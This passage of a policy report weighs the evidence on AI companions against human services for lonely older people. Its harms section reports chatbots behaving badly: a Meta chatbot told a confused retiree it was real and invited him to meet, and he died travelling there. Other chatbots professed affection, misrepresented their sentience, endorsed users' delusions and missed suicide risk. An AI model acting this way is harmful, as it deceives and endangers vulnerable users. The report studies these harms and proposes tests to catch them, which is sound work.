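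A preliminary SBU study in 2025 also found few studies of social prescribing for people over 60 and concluded that Sweden needed more good ones before introducing it. England introduced it without waiting for such studies. *Caring for the lonely*, an article that makes an ethical case for social prescribing, says there is no robust randomised trial of its effect on loneliness.

### Friends in Nature in Helsinki

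Two trials published in 2026 partly fill this gap. Both tested Friends in Nature, a programme developed by the EU-funded RECETAS project, in which small groups of lonely people meet weekly for nine weeks. Trained facilitators lead the sessions, which combine group discussion and mutual support with outings to parks, gardens or the coast. *Nature-based social interventions to address loneliness among vulnerable populations* describes the method as an adaptation of Circle of Friends, a Finnish group programme for lonely older people.

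Pitkälä, Rautiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of nature-based group intervention in loneliness and health-related quality-of-life*, randomised 319 lonely residents of 22 assisted living facilities in the Helsinki area, 162 to the programme and 157 to usual care. The residents' average age was 83, two thirds were frail and 55% had dementia. They averaged 21 on a common 30-point test of cognition, according to *Participants’ baseline characteristics and feedback of the nature-based social intervention*. Many trials of loneliness programmes exclude people like this, as does New York's ElliQ programme.

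After three months, loneliness had fallen by 2.2 points in the programme group (interval 0.9 to 3.5) and by 0.1 points in the usual-care group. The 2.1-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025), which implies an interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.9 points.

Pitkälä and colleagues used a modified version of the 11-item De Jong Gierveld scale described earlier, so these points are not equivalent to points on the original. With about 160 people in each group, intervals this wide imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of around 8 points. Scores could hardly vary that much on a scale from 0 to 11, so the modified scale must have a longer range. The gap between the groups was small, at about 0.25 standard deviations. An official who applied the two-point rule from Barcelona to the 2.2 points would think the average resident had improved meaningfully, when the average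 gain was much smaller than that.

The gap narrowed at six and twelve months. Overall health-related quality of life did not differ between the groups, though sleep, one of its components, improved in the programme group. Loneliness fell more among men, residents under 85, residents who were not frail and those who scored above 20 on the cognitive test. PARO also did more for people with milder impairment. Residents who attended more sessions and spent longer outdoors also benefited more, but healthier residents probably found both easier.

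The press accounts are more positive. The University of Helsinki's *Nature-based group activities improve wellbeing among older adults experiencing loneliness* reports that nine weeks of activities can reduce loneliness and improve sleep and memory. It leaves out that the effect faded and that quality of life did not change overall. The claim about memory may also go too far, since Pitkälä, Kolster and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of nature-based group intervention on lonely older adults*, report better results on the Clock Drawing test and interpret them as improved executive function, the ability to plan and organise.

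People in usual care had no weekly visitor, outings or group. The trial therefore shows that the whole package helped for a while, but it cannot separate the effects of nature, company and attention. That matters less than it did with PARO, because the agency wants to provide company. Politeness may still have affected the results, since only one group had facilitators to please.

Kaisu Pitkälä, who led the trial, believes a longer programme would have produced better results. *Connecting through nature* (2024), a review of 38 articles on nature-based groups, also found longer programmes more promising, though the quantitative studies it covered were small. Circle of Friends may offer a cheaper way to make the benefit last. Its groups in Finland have attracted more than 13,000 older people, and 65% of the groups have kept meeting on their own after the official sessions ended. An AI companion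 cannot leave its user with a group of friends when the funding stops. But the 65% figure counts groups, so it does not show how many people kept coming or whether they stayed less lonely.

### Friends in Nature in Barcelona

The Barcelona trial tested the same programme against a tougher alternative. It recruited 320 lonely adults from 12 poorer neighbourhoods, with a median age of about 63. Half joined a group. The other half received signposting, which consisted of a 30-minute interview and a list of nearby nature activities. The trial therefore compared two forms of social prescribing and had no untreated group.

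*Helping People Connect with Nature and the Community Reduces Loneliness* (2026), from ISGlobal, which led the trial, reports that average loneliness across all participants fell by 10.5% after three months and 16.8% after a year. Loneliness did not differ significantly between the two groups at three months, and health-related quality of life did not change significantly. *Evaluating the social return on investment of nature-based social prescribing* (Papon, Puntscher and colleagues, 2026) gives the averages for people who answered both times.

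| | Groups, start | Groups, three months | Signposting, start | Signposting, three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (0 to 11, lower is better) | 6.55 | 5.98 | 7.28 | 6.33 |
| Health-related quality of life (1 is full health) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Capability (1 is full capability) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Loneliness fell by 0.57 points among people offered nine weeks of facilitated group outings and by 0.95 points among those offered signposting, a cheaper option consisting of an interview and a list. If participants' before and after scores correlated at 0.7, the interval around the 0.38-point difference runs from about 1.0 in favour of signposting to 0.3 in favour of the groups. On average, the outings therefore added little or nothing beyond signposting.

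The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show that signposting works or support the claim in ISGlobal's headline that helping people connect reduces loneliness. Regression to the mean would have lowered both groups' loneliness scores, probably more in the signposted group, which started out lonelier.

People who were lonelier and in poorer emotional health at the start benefited more from the groups than from signposting. This fits with the Helsinki result and makes sense, because someone who feels low is less likely to act on a list of activities. But in a trial with no overall difference, some subgroup will often appear to benefit by chance, so an agency should treat this as a reason to test the groups with very lonely people, but not yet to fund the groups.

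A separate analysis of the trial seems to favour the groups. Papon and colleagues estimated that, after three months, people in the groups were 1.35 times as likely as signposted people to have improved by two points or more. The interval runs from 0.84 to 2.18, so this could be chance. Drop-out probably also inflates the ratio, because the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as not having improved. By three months, 30 of the 160 people in the groups had no loneliness score, compared with 57 of the 160 who had signposting. If 30% of those who remained in each arm had improved, this method would give 24% for the groups and 19% for signposting, a ratio of about 1.26 with no real difference. The researchers say that counting drop-outs this way overstates the programme's effect.

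A model then projected the results over a lifetime and estimated that people in the groups would gain an extra 2.6 years of reduced loneliness. In the first year, the only one with trial data, the gain was 0.06 years, or about three weeks. Most of the rest comes from assuming that nobody relapses after 12 months. In Helsinki, the advantage over usual care was already shrinking at six months.

Officials comparing programmes should give no weight to the estimate by Papon, Puntscher and colleagues that the groups returned €1.48 in social value for every extra euro spent. The calculation counts 108 of 130 group members as having improved by at least two points on an 11-point loneliness scale, or at least 216 points in total. But the average fall of 0.57 points amounts to only 74 points for the whole group. The other 22 people would have had to become lonelier by about 6.5 points on average, which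 is hardly credible. The return also drops below one euro if participants would have gained just over 3% of the benefit elsewhere.

Including research and development, the groups cost €419 per person and signposting cost €233. Staff and other delivery costs alone were about €227 for the groups and €41 for signposting. At recent exchange rates, the roughly $840 that New York spends on an ElliQ for a year would cover the delivery costs of about three places in a Barcelona group. But staff in New York would cost more, and each place provides 18 hours of company over nine weeks, while a robot is there all day.

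Groups can also cause harm. Some participants in Barcelona fell out with others, some felt distressed when they compared themselves with the rest of the group, and some were injured during activities. These events were unusual, but they led people to leave the programme early.

A third trial, in Prague, tests Friends in Nature with people over 60 who live in the community. Of the three trials' participants, they most resemble the people New York gives its robots to.

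### Phone calls from volunteers

A phone call is the closest human equivalent of an AI companion, because the person stays at home and someone talks to them. The Hong Kong trial described earlier, in which Tang and colleagues randomised 1,151 people, is much larger than any trial of an AI companion. Its participants were also "digitally excluded", so a chatbot app would be unlikely to reach them.

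Psychiatric News' *Brief Lay-Delivered Phone Interventions Can Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* reports that behavioural activation and mindfulness both reduced loneliness significantly more than "befriending" calls at 12 months, but the gain from behavioural activation was less than one point on the UCLA loneliness scale. Any detectable difference a year after four weeks of calls is impressive, though heavy drop-out makes even this small gain uncertain.

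The befriending group serves the same purpose as the toy seal in the PARO trial. Because all three groups had a volunteer who rang them, listened and took an interest, the gain measures only what a structured method adds to a friendly chat. The value of the chat itself may be much larger or nothing, and researchers would have to compare befriending calls with no calls to find out.

ElliQ's suggestions of breathing exercises and activities resemble the structured part of the Hong Kong calls, and its small talk resembles the befriending. If the structured part adds as little when a machine delivers it as it did in those calls, most of any benefit would have to come from the conversation. Agencies would then need to know whether talking with a machine relieves loneliness as well as talking with a volunteer. The Hong Kong trial did not test this, because every caller was human.

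### Which human services have better evidence than AI companions?

Facilitated groups have better evidence than companions, at least for frail residents of assisted living. The Helsinki trial followed 319 participants for a year, with loneliness as a main outcome. In the pooled loneliness analysis for talking companions, only the Pepper trial, with 22 people, compared a machine with no machine. Structured phone support also has better evidence than companions, since the Hong Kong trial was larger than the Helsinki trial and used an active control group. For both groups and phone support, the evidence shows a small benefit. A companion that reduced loneliness by 0.25 standard deviations and sustained that reduction for a year would do better than the Helsinki groups, whose advantage faded.

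The evidence that link workers and signposting reduce loneliness is no better than the evidence for AI companions. Researchers have studied link workers on a far larger scale, but 4.1 million survey responses in England showed no change in isolation, and the Irish trial did not measure loneliness. An agency therefore cannot reject a companion on the grounds that a referral service is known to work better. Link workers are justified separately because they also help with problems such as debt and housing, which a companion can do little about.

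None of these trials compared a human service with an AI companion, and their participants differed in age, health and living arrangements. Their results still give agencies some idea of what to offer different people. A care home with lonely residents who have mild dementia should try facilitated groups before buying talking robots. For someone who lives alone and can't get out, regular calls from trained volunteers are the better-tested choice. An AI companion makes most sense for people who have turned down both services or live where neither is available, because they would probably get no help otherwise.

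## Does the device add to human care or replace it?

If someone gets no human care, a companion has none to replace. But most people an agency serves have some, such as visits from a home-care worker, phone calls from a daughter, or a weekly bingo night. If the device leaves that contact in place, any comfort it gives is extra. If it replaces the contact, which is known as substitution, the person may lose more than they gain.

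Substitution depends on who cuts back, and the signs differ in each case.

| Who cuts back | How it might happen | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | It shortens home visits or drops check-up calls because the device now asks how someone slept | Visit logs and care plans showing paid hours per client |
| Relatives, friends or care staff | A son who hears that his mother is fine phones less often, or staff leave a resident alone with a robot | Contact diaries and interviews with relatives, or observation in a care home |
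| The older person | She stays in to talk to the device, or stops ringing a friend | Group attendance, invitations she turned down and calls she made herself |

All these records need a comparison group. Contact often shrinks in later life because friends die or people stop driving, and agencies tend to offer companions to those whose contact is already shrinking. An agency that only compared contact before and after the device arrived would blame it for losses that would have happened anyway.

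### The claim that everyone gains

Advocates of care robots often say that robots help the people who use them and also free staff for work that needs a human, which ethicists call the double-benefit argument. Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, checked both claims against 39 reports of comparative studies published up to 2021. About a third of these only compared the same people before and after robots were introduced.

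The claim about users' wellbeing has some support, almost all of it for PARO, the robotic seal. Studies linked PARO with better mood, less agitation and lower use of some medicines. People became more sociable when they used the seal in a group, but studies that left them alone with it did not report this. One study found that people with severe dementia wandered more with PARO than without it.

The claim that devices free staff time for other care has very little support. Haltaufderheide and colleagues found no evidence that devices had relieved care workers of tasks, or that anyone had spent the time saved on other care. They suspect that staff instead take on the new work of supervising the device. If PARO helps most when a care worker runs the session, it uses staff time.

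They overstate the case against robots in one respect. Their abstract calls such devices "far less effective" than plush toys, but their results section reports very few differences between PARO and a toy. They also list, but don't discuss, a trial of 60 people recovering from a hospital stay for lung disease, in which a robot called iRobi helped patients keep to their treatment and saved money overall.

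A device that saves care workers time adds to human care only if clients get that time back. Suppose a care worker makes 12 half-hour visits in a six-hour day, and an AI companion saves her ten minutes of routine questions at each one. The agency could let her spend those ten minutes talking to the client, or it could give her 18 visits of 20 minutes. Both count as efficiency, but the second cuts each client's time with her by a third.

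### Robots and staff in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has the best evidence on what employers do after they buy robots. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About a quarter had a robot. Monitoring systems, which alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls, were the most common, followed by aids for lifting people.

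Homes with robots were larger and better equipped, so comparing them directly with other homes would be misleading. The researchers used government subsidies instead. Some prefectures had begun paying about half the price of a robot, and they differed in how many robots they planned to subsidise. If those plans were unrelated to how easily local homes could hire staff, any staffing difference that follows the plans should come from the robots. Economists call this the instrumental variable method.

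By this method, homes that adopted robots had 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, and their managers were less likely to call staff retention a problem. The homes could legally have cut staff, since Japan requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents and the long-stay homes had one for every 1.2. This is good evidence that robots do not inevitably push staff out.

However, all of the growth was among staff on temporary or part-time contracts, and the survey counted workers but not their hours. A home that replaces six full-time workers with twelve half-time ones has six more employees but provides no more hours of care. Robots had no significant effect on revenue growth, and the government fixes prices and most homes are nearly full, so it is hard to see how homes paid for a quarter more staff unless many of the new workers had short hours. Residents may have had more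 human contact, or the same amount from more people.

The Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's press summary, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, goes further than the study. It describes a comparison of staffing trends, but the survey covers only one year, so it cannot track homes over time. The headline's claim about quality also needs other support, because the study tested staffing, retention, revenue and the hiring of foreign workers.

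Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's companion study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, followed homes over time. It found that after robots arrived, care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, and homes used fewer restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers. This is the closest anyone has come to showing the second half of the double benefit. The results varied by type of robot, though, and the study also found more falls in homes with robots that help residents move around.

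The anthropologist James Wright describes a very different experience in the Association for Anthropology, Gerontology and the Life Course's *Relatives and Robots*. Over seven months, a Japanese care home tried the lifting machine Hug, the humanoid robot Pepper, and PARO. The attempts failed. Staff had to move the robots, clean them, start them up, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them in use and put them away. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright as saying the robots "themselves required care". The home's director decided that none of them saved enough work.

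Both accounts can be right, because a bed sensor works while staff do something else, but PARO and Pepper need someone beside them. Only 2.8% of the homes in the 2017 survey, about 24, had a robot meant for communication, so the encouraging staffing figures are almost no evidence about companions. A companion in a private home also needs looking after, by relatives or the agency. In South Korea, 구 quotes a health centre worker whose duties include managing the Chorongi dolls.

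The labour market also limits what other countries can learn from Japan. Care employers there have about twice as many vacancies per applicant as the average employer, so a care home has good reason to keep its staff. But an agency that can find workers and cannot afford them has an incentive to cut staff.

### What happened with CareCall

CareCall, a telephone service from the South Korean internet company Naver, is much closer to an AI companion. Once or twice a week, an LLM phones people who live alone and chats for two or three minutes about their meals, sleep, health and outings. Software flags possible problems on a dashboard, and a human worker follows them up. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo et al., 2023) examines a 2022 pilot in Seoul through workshops and interviews with 34 users, workers and developers. The users were in their 50s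 and 60s, younger than most people who get an ElliQ, and most people in the pilot were poor.

In that pilot, the service added to human contact. Public officials were already making check-up calls to most recipients, and the city continued these calls, partly because the pilot was short. It also hired 14 part-time workers to listen to the recordings and call people who seemed unwell. Two of the workers learned from the recordings that users had been in hospital, and called to ask how they were. Some users cried when a worker called, and said they would not otherwise have spoken to anyone that day.

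Workers liked CareCall because it spared them from repeatedly asking the same questions. One doubted that she could have called her 26 people twice a week herself. She also thought calls between people were impractical because they tend to wander and can last half an hour. But a lonely person may enjoy the digressions most.

The calls also uncovered needs that CareCall could not meet. Users asked for lunch deliveries, a working refrigerator and someone to go with them to the doctor. In some towns, welfare officers ran the service and could arrange the lunches, but Seoul's part-time workers could only sympathise and pass the request on. An agency that adopts such a service may therefore need more staff to follow up on users' requests.

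Naver has since taken CareCall to Japan, where the city of Izumo began using it in December 2024. In its entry in *第4回 Digi田甲子園*, a Japanese government contest for digital projects, Naver Cloud Japan reported a 20-fold gain in efficiency, with five workers calling 10,000 people, a job that used to take 100 workers. That is 2,000 people per worker, or a little over a minute each in a 40-hour week. In Seoul, the workers Jo and colleagues interviewed each followed 20 to 28 people in a 16-hour week, or at least half an hour per person.

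These figures alone cannot show whether the AI calls replace human ones. The contest entry describes areas with too few staff to support older people at all, and there the AI calls are extra. If a city cut its callers from 100 to five, the same calls would replace nearly all the human ones. A buyer should ask how many recipients were getting calls from a person before the service began. This matters more as the service spreads. Naver and Izumo presented it to Japanese local governments at a trade fair in May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026).

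Naver's own evaluation does not settle whether CareCall adds to human care or replaces it. For Naver's *2026 네이버 케어콜 사회적가치 측정* (2026), a Yonsei University team surveyed the agencies that use CareCall and counted administrative efficiency as a benefit alongside relief from isolation. Agencies can judge their own workload, but clients would have to be asked whether they feel less isolated.

### Do users see less of other people?

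An AI companion offers company without obligations. One CareCall user said that friends who call may suggest going out for dinner, and that he feels uncomfortable refusing when he is depressed. Talking to the AI instead could be a relief on evenings when he would have stayed at home anyway, or it could gradually make staying at home easier. Similarly, Martha Lipham skipped bingo to talk to ElliQ.

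The largest experiment on this question involved younger people, aged 40 on average. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations on any topic.

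People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, after adjustment for their starting scores. They were also more emotionally dependent on it and showed more signs of compulsive use, though all these differences were small.

This part of the study is correlational, because participants chose how long to talk. They averaged about five minutes a day, but one person averaged nearly 28. Someone whose marriage breaks down in the second week will probably become lonelier, go out less and talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT has no effect on their loneliness or how often they go out. Adjusting for starting scores cannot correct for this, because the breakdown happened later. Researchers would have to assign usage to find out what heavy use does, for example by limiting half the users to ten minutes a day.

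The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain the declines.

Random assignment gives better evidence about the type of chatbot. People with either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. But the researchers adjusted for time spent, which itself depended on the type of chatbot. People talked for 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes with text. Adjusting for something that the assignment changed can make the groups unequal again. The same caution applies to the finding that personal conversations, the closest to what a companion offers, left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than conversations on any topic.

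Older participants became more dependent on the chatbot than younger ones. But participants averaged 40 years old, with a standard deviation under 12, so few can have been near 83, the average age of New York's clients.

Later studies have not filled the gap for older people. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources published up to January 2026 and described the evidence on whether these agents displace human relationships as thin. In the Guangzhou survey by Chen and colleagues, chatbot users had fewer human ties than non-users. They may have turned to chatbots because they had few friends, or let friendships lapse once they had a chatbot.

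Reports of older people relying on companions are also becoming more common. A June 2026 article by 구 has a headline about older people who depend on companion AI. But depending on a device is different from replacing people with it. A woman may miss her doll badly when it breaks and still see her friends as often as before, while a man with no strong feelings about his device may have stopped going out. An agency therefore has to measure people's contact with others as well as their attachment to the device.

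### Is a companion better than nothing?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case against care robots in 2006. They argued that older people need human contact in almost every part of their care, and that tight budgets would lead providers to use robots to reduce that contact. They also objected that the comfort a robot gives rests on deception, because the robot appears to care about a person but does not.

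The argument about budgets is a prediction, and the evidence on it is mixed. Japanese nursing homes took on more staff when they adopted robots, though the staff may have worked shorter hours. Izumo's figures show why a finance department might reduce staff instead.

The objection about deception does not apply to every user. One CareCall user said it was nice to have someone to talk to "even though it's a machine", and another felt more at ease because the AI has no feelings to hurt. Their comfort did not depend on a false belief. A doll that says it waited all day for its owner is harder to defend, especially when dementia prevents the owner from recognizing that this is untrue. To avoid misleading users, CareCall's developers trained the system not to suggest outings it could never join, such as a hike.

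Defenders of AI companions reply that many older people would otherwise have no company. This is a strong argument where it is true. If an agency refuses a companion to a man with no visitors because he deserves human company, he is left with neither. But the argument depends on what the agency would otherwise have done for him.

Most recipients in Seoul already had calls from officials, so they would have had some human contact without the device. One user had signed up for check-up calls from a welfare centre, a health centre and a church. In New York, the alternative depends on what else the money could buy. The state pays about $70 a month for each ElliQ. If an hour of a paid caller's time cost $35 in total, the same money would buy a call of nearly half an hour every week. Some people would still prefer a robot that is available at three in the morning, and they may be right, but the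 fair comparison is with the weekly call.

An agency can also cause the lack of care that it compares the companion against. Suppose a county cuts its home visits and then offers companions to the people who lost them. The companion is better than nothing for those people this year, but it also makes the cut easier to keep. The right comparison is with the visits they had before.

### A rule that an agency could apply

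To test whether the device replaces human contact, an agency can count each recipient's weekly hours of contact with other people. Visit logs supply the hours with paid staff, and the one-week diary described earlier supplies the rest. The agency should record calls and visits separately, because an hour on the phone is a poor substitute for an hour in person.

The rule could have two parts:

- The agency does not reduce anyone's paid hours because they have a device.
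- After six months, recipients have lost no more than one hour of human contact a week compared with similar people who have no device.

One hour is a judgement, and the limit should be lower for people who have only two or three hours to begin with.

The second part needs a large group. If changes in weekly contact have a standard deviation of five hours, comparing 100 people with a device to 100 without would measure the difference to within about 1.4 hours, so it could not rule out a loss of more than an hour even if the device had no effect. With 417 in each group, the number New York's 834 robots would have allowed, the margin would be about 0.7 hours, which is enough.

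If contact falls by more than the limit, the agency should be able to tell from the diary and the visit logs who cut back. It can restore its own visits, and it can tell a son that the device is no reason to phone less. If the recipient cut back, the agency should ask why before acting, because a woman who gave up a bingo night she never enjoyed may have lost very little.

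## What harms must be ruled out first?

An AI companion can hurt someone without reducing their contact with other people, for example by telling a frail man how to change a ceiling light alone. An agency cannot prove that such harms will never happen, but it can decide how often it would tolerate each one and test whether the device stays below that limit. Much of this testing can happen before any older person receives a device.

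### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes a 76-year-old man who lived with his wife in New Jersey. A stroke in 2017 had ended his career as a chef, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger he chatted with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta had given the picture of a young woman. He told it about his stroke and his confusion. The chatbot professed feelings for him and proposed a meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied "I'm REAL" and gave him an address and a door code in New York City.

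On 25 March 2025 he packed a bag. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going. His wife hid his phone, and police officers told her they could not stop him. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. His family found the messages the day after the fall.

The case shows that a label may not protect a confused person. The chat opened with a warning that AI generates the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. The letters "AI" stood in small type under the name, beside a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. The whole conversation was about a thousand words long, so the harm did not require months of attachment. A rule against enrolling people with diagnosed dementia, like New York's for ElliQ, might not have excluded him, because the earliest dementia screening his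 wife could get him was three months away.

One case cannot show how often this happens, and no rate can be calculated because nobody knows how many confused older people talk to Meta's chatbots. The behaviour was not a single malfunction, since a Reuters reporter received similar invitations from the same chatbot four months after the death. But the case does not show that other companions would behave this way, because Meta's internal rules placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people. ElliQ looks like a lamp and is unlikely to be mistaken for a person. Hyodol plays a grandchild, and a confused owner might hurry home because she thinks a child is alone there.

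An inexpensive test is to have someone play a confused user and ask the device, in many different wordings, whether it is real, where it lives and whether they can visit. The device fails if it ever says it is a person or proposes a meeting.

### Dependence and the loss of the device

An AI companion is available at any hour and can profess affection without limit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Every participant's chatbot had claimed romantic or strong platonic affinity with them and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Conversations with such tactics were about twice as long as those without. The tactics may have kept people talking, or longer conversations may have given the chatbot more chances to use them. Because the study included only people who reported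 harm, it can't establish how common these tactics are among ordinary users.

Some participants devised rituals to carry the memory of "their" chatbot from one session to the next, and checked that it was still the same one. Li and colleagues point out that providers keep changing the models, instructions and memory features behind these products, so a companion's personality can shift. A person can therefore lose a companion while still having the device. An agency should treat a major update as a possible withdrawal of the companion and warn recipients about it.

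Before deployment, a tester could say goodnight to the device in a hundred conversations and count how often it pleads, expresses hurt or raises a new topic to keep the user talking. During a trial, the post-removal measurements described earlier would detect distress if interviewers ask about grief and sleep as well as loneliness.

### Agreement with false beliefs

Developers train LLMs partly on human approval, which can make them too agreeable. When someone starts to believe that her neighbours are spying on her, other people usually express some doubt. A companion that agrees with her removes that check, and she may talk to it more than to anyone else.

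*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots for delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion. It used real transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model received 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, and wrote the next reply to each. Another LLM judged the replies. Delusion-linked behaviour appeared in 86% of the judged replies from the original chats, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same material. The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone wrong, so the rates are far higher than an ordinary user would encounter. They still show that the choice of model can change the risk fourfold.

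Long conversation histories made some behaviour worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. New York reports 33.6 interactions a day for ElliQ, so a user would exchange 350 messages in about five days if each interaction is one message each way. A product that keeps only a summary of past conversations might behave differently, but a test that always starts from a fresh conversation would leave out the accumulated history a device has for most of its use.

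Suppose an older woman tells her AI companion that her niece is stealing from her. This may be a delusion, which is common in dementia, or it may be true. Agreeing with her could feed a delusion, while reassuring her could hide abuse. In either case, the safe response is to take her seriously without confirming the accusation, and to tell someone other than the niece who can check.

Other false beliefs are best left alone. If a widower says his wife will be home for dinner, correcting him may make him grieve again. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot safety for older people, includes a safety policy under which models should avoid confrontational "reality-checking" and memory quizzes. Scorers therefore need to separate false beliefs that could lead to danger from those that comfort the person.

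### Wrong advice and missed emergencies

The ceiling light example comes from GrandGuard, which covers requests that are harmless for most adults but risky for frail ones. Fan and colleagues put 500 such requests to ten LLMs and counted a reply as safe only if it both acknowledged the risk and avoided enabling it. By this measure, 10% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were unsafe, compared with 44% from GPT-5.1 and 77% from GPT-4.1 mini. The standard is strict, since a cautious reply that never mentions the user's age-related risk still fails. The shares of replies that neither acknowledged the risk nor avoided enabling it were 3%, 14% and 28%, respectively.

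Many models could identify unsafe requests when asked, but still gave unsafe replies to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash classed 95% of the requests as unsafe, yet only 45% of its replies were safe. When the researchers added a program that checked each request and gave the model guidance before it replied, the share of safe replies rose to 89%. An agency should therefore test the finished product, including the supplier's safeguards, because knowing which model it uses is not enough to judge its safety.

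In *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists scored three chatbots' answers to 90 questions from the viewpoint of older people or their carers, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. The questions were split evenly between low, moderate and high risk. An acceptable answer had to be accurate and safe, convey enough urgency, and identify the warning signs.

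| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, low-risk questions | 93% | 90% | 80% |
| Acceptable answers, high-risk questions | 63% | 50% | 37% |
| High-risk answers that were not urgent enough | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| High-risk answers with a major safety error | 13% | 20% | 33% |

There were only 30 questions at each level, so the interval around ChatGPT's 63% runs from about 46% to 78%, and the pattern matters more than the exact figures. An agency that tested a companion only with everyday questions would see it at its best. Doubao, the weakest of the three, is also the app most chatbot users in the Guangzhou survey talked to for company.

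The most common major error was to underestimate suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, and 24% of their ratings were "high potential for harm". The chatbots almost always detected a possible risk, but in 53% of the ratings on the next step, they had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in immediate danger. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that its companion detects suicidal talk even if the companion responds badly to it. Companion products may also be less prepared than general assistants. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, 7 of 15 companion chatbots had a content policy on self-harm, compared with all 10 general assistants.

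These studies used written conversations, which cannot test whether a device detects a fall or a stroke. A fall may sound like a thud followed by silence, and the first sign of a stroke may be slurred speech, which speech-to-text software could transcribe incorrectly. ElliQ heard Dorothy Elicati calling out after her fall, but one success does not show how many falls it misses. Testers should play recordings of slurred speech, and of cries from the next room with the television on. They should also count false alarms over ordinary days. At one false alarm per device per month, New York's 834 robots would produce about 27 calls a day, and staff would soon respond more slowly.

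### Money

A companion could cost someone money by failing to recognise a scam or by giving bad advice. It could also sell things, and a suggestion to upgrade is hard to refuse when it comes from a companion the person loves. Fan and colleagues found that financial exploitation through chatbots was a recurring pattern in 25 reports of AI harming older people, and their list of risks includes influence over wills and estates. Such reports show that the harm occurs but not how often, because nobody counts the users who lost nothing.

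Testers can play a man whose new online friend has asked him to send gift cards and not tell his daughter, or a woman who wants to leave her flat to the robot. A good companion would point out the danger and suggest talking to someone trustworthy. Selling by the supplier is easier to deal with, because the agency can forbid it in the contract and search the test conversations for any product, subscription or donation the device brings up.

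### Recordings of the home

The user may have agreed to a camera and a microphone in the home, but visitors have not. A daughter may talk about her divorce in her mother's kitchen, and a home-care worker cannot avoid the device without giving up her job.

A single consent question at sign-up would also miss differences in what users are willing to share and with whom. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, asked 80 older people about data sharing after they had used a voice assistant for three days. Their comfort depended on the kind of information and who would receive it, and they were generally happier for the assistant to use their data than for clinicians or relatives to see it. A feature that reassures relatives may therefore be the one the user likes least, which the question would also miss.

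The assistant in that study processed speech without storing the audio, so a companion can work without keeping recordings. But it kept full transcripts, which can also include visitors' words.

An agency can find out what a device keeps by running it for a week in an empty flat, where actors playing a relative and a care worker each use distinctive invented phrases. The agency then asks the supplier for everything it holds on that household and searches those records for the phrases, while a technician checks what the device sent over the internet. A supplier that cannot produce the records also fails the test.

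### When the supplier fails or the owner dies

Character.AI, an American company whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, users talk with these characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange. The bankruptcy made those stored chats an asset to sell.

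*Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing California's attorney general, reports more than 21 million American accounts. The sale would include chats linked to users' profiles and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, noting that the company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only bidder disclosed before the auction had been formed a day before it was selected. In early December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would continue and users' data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

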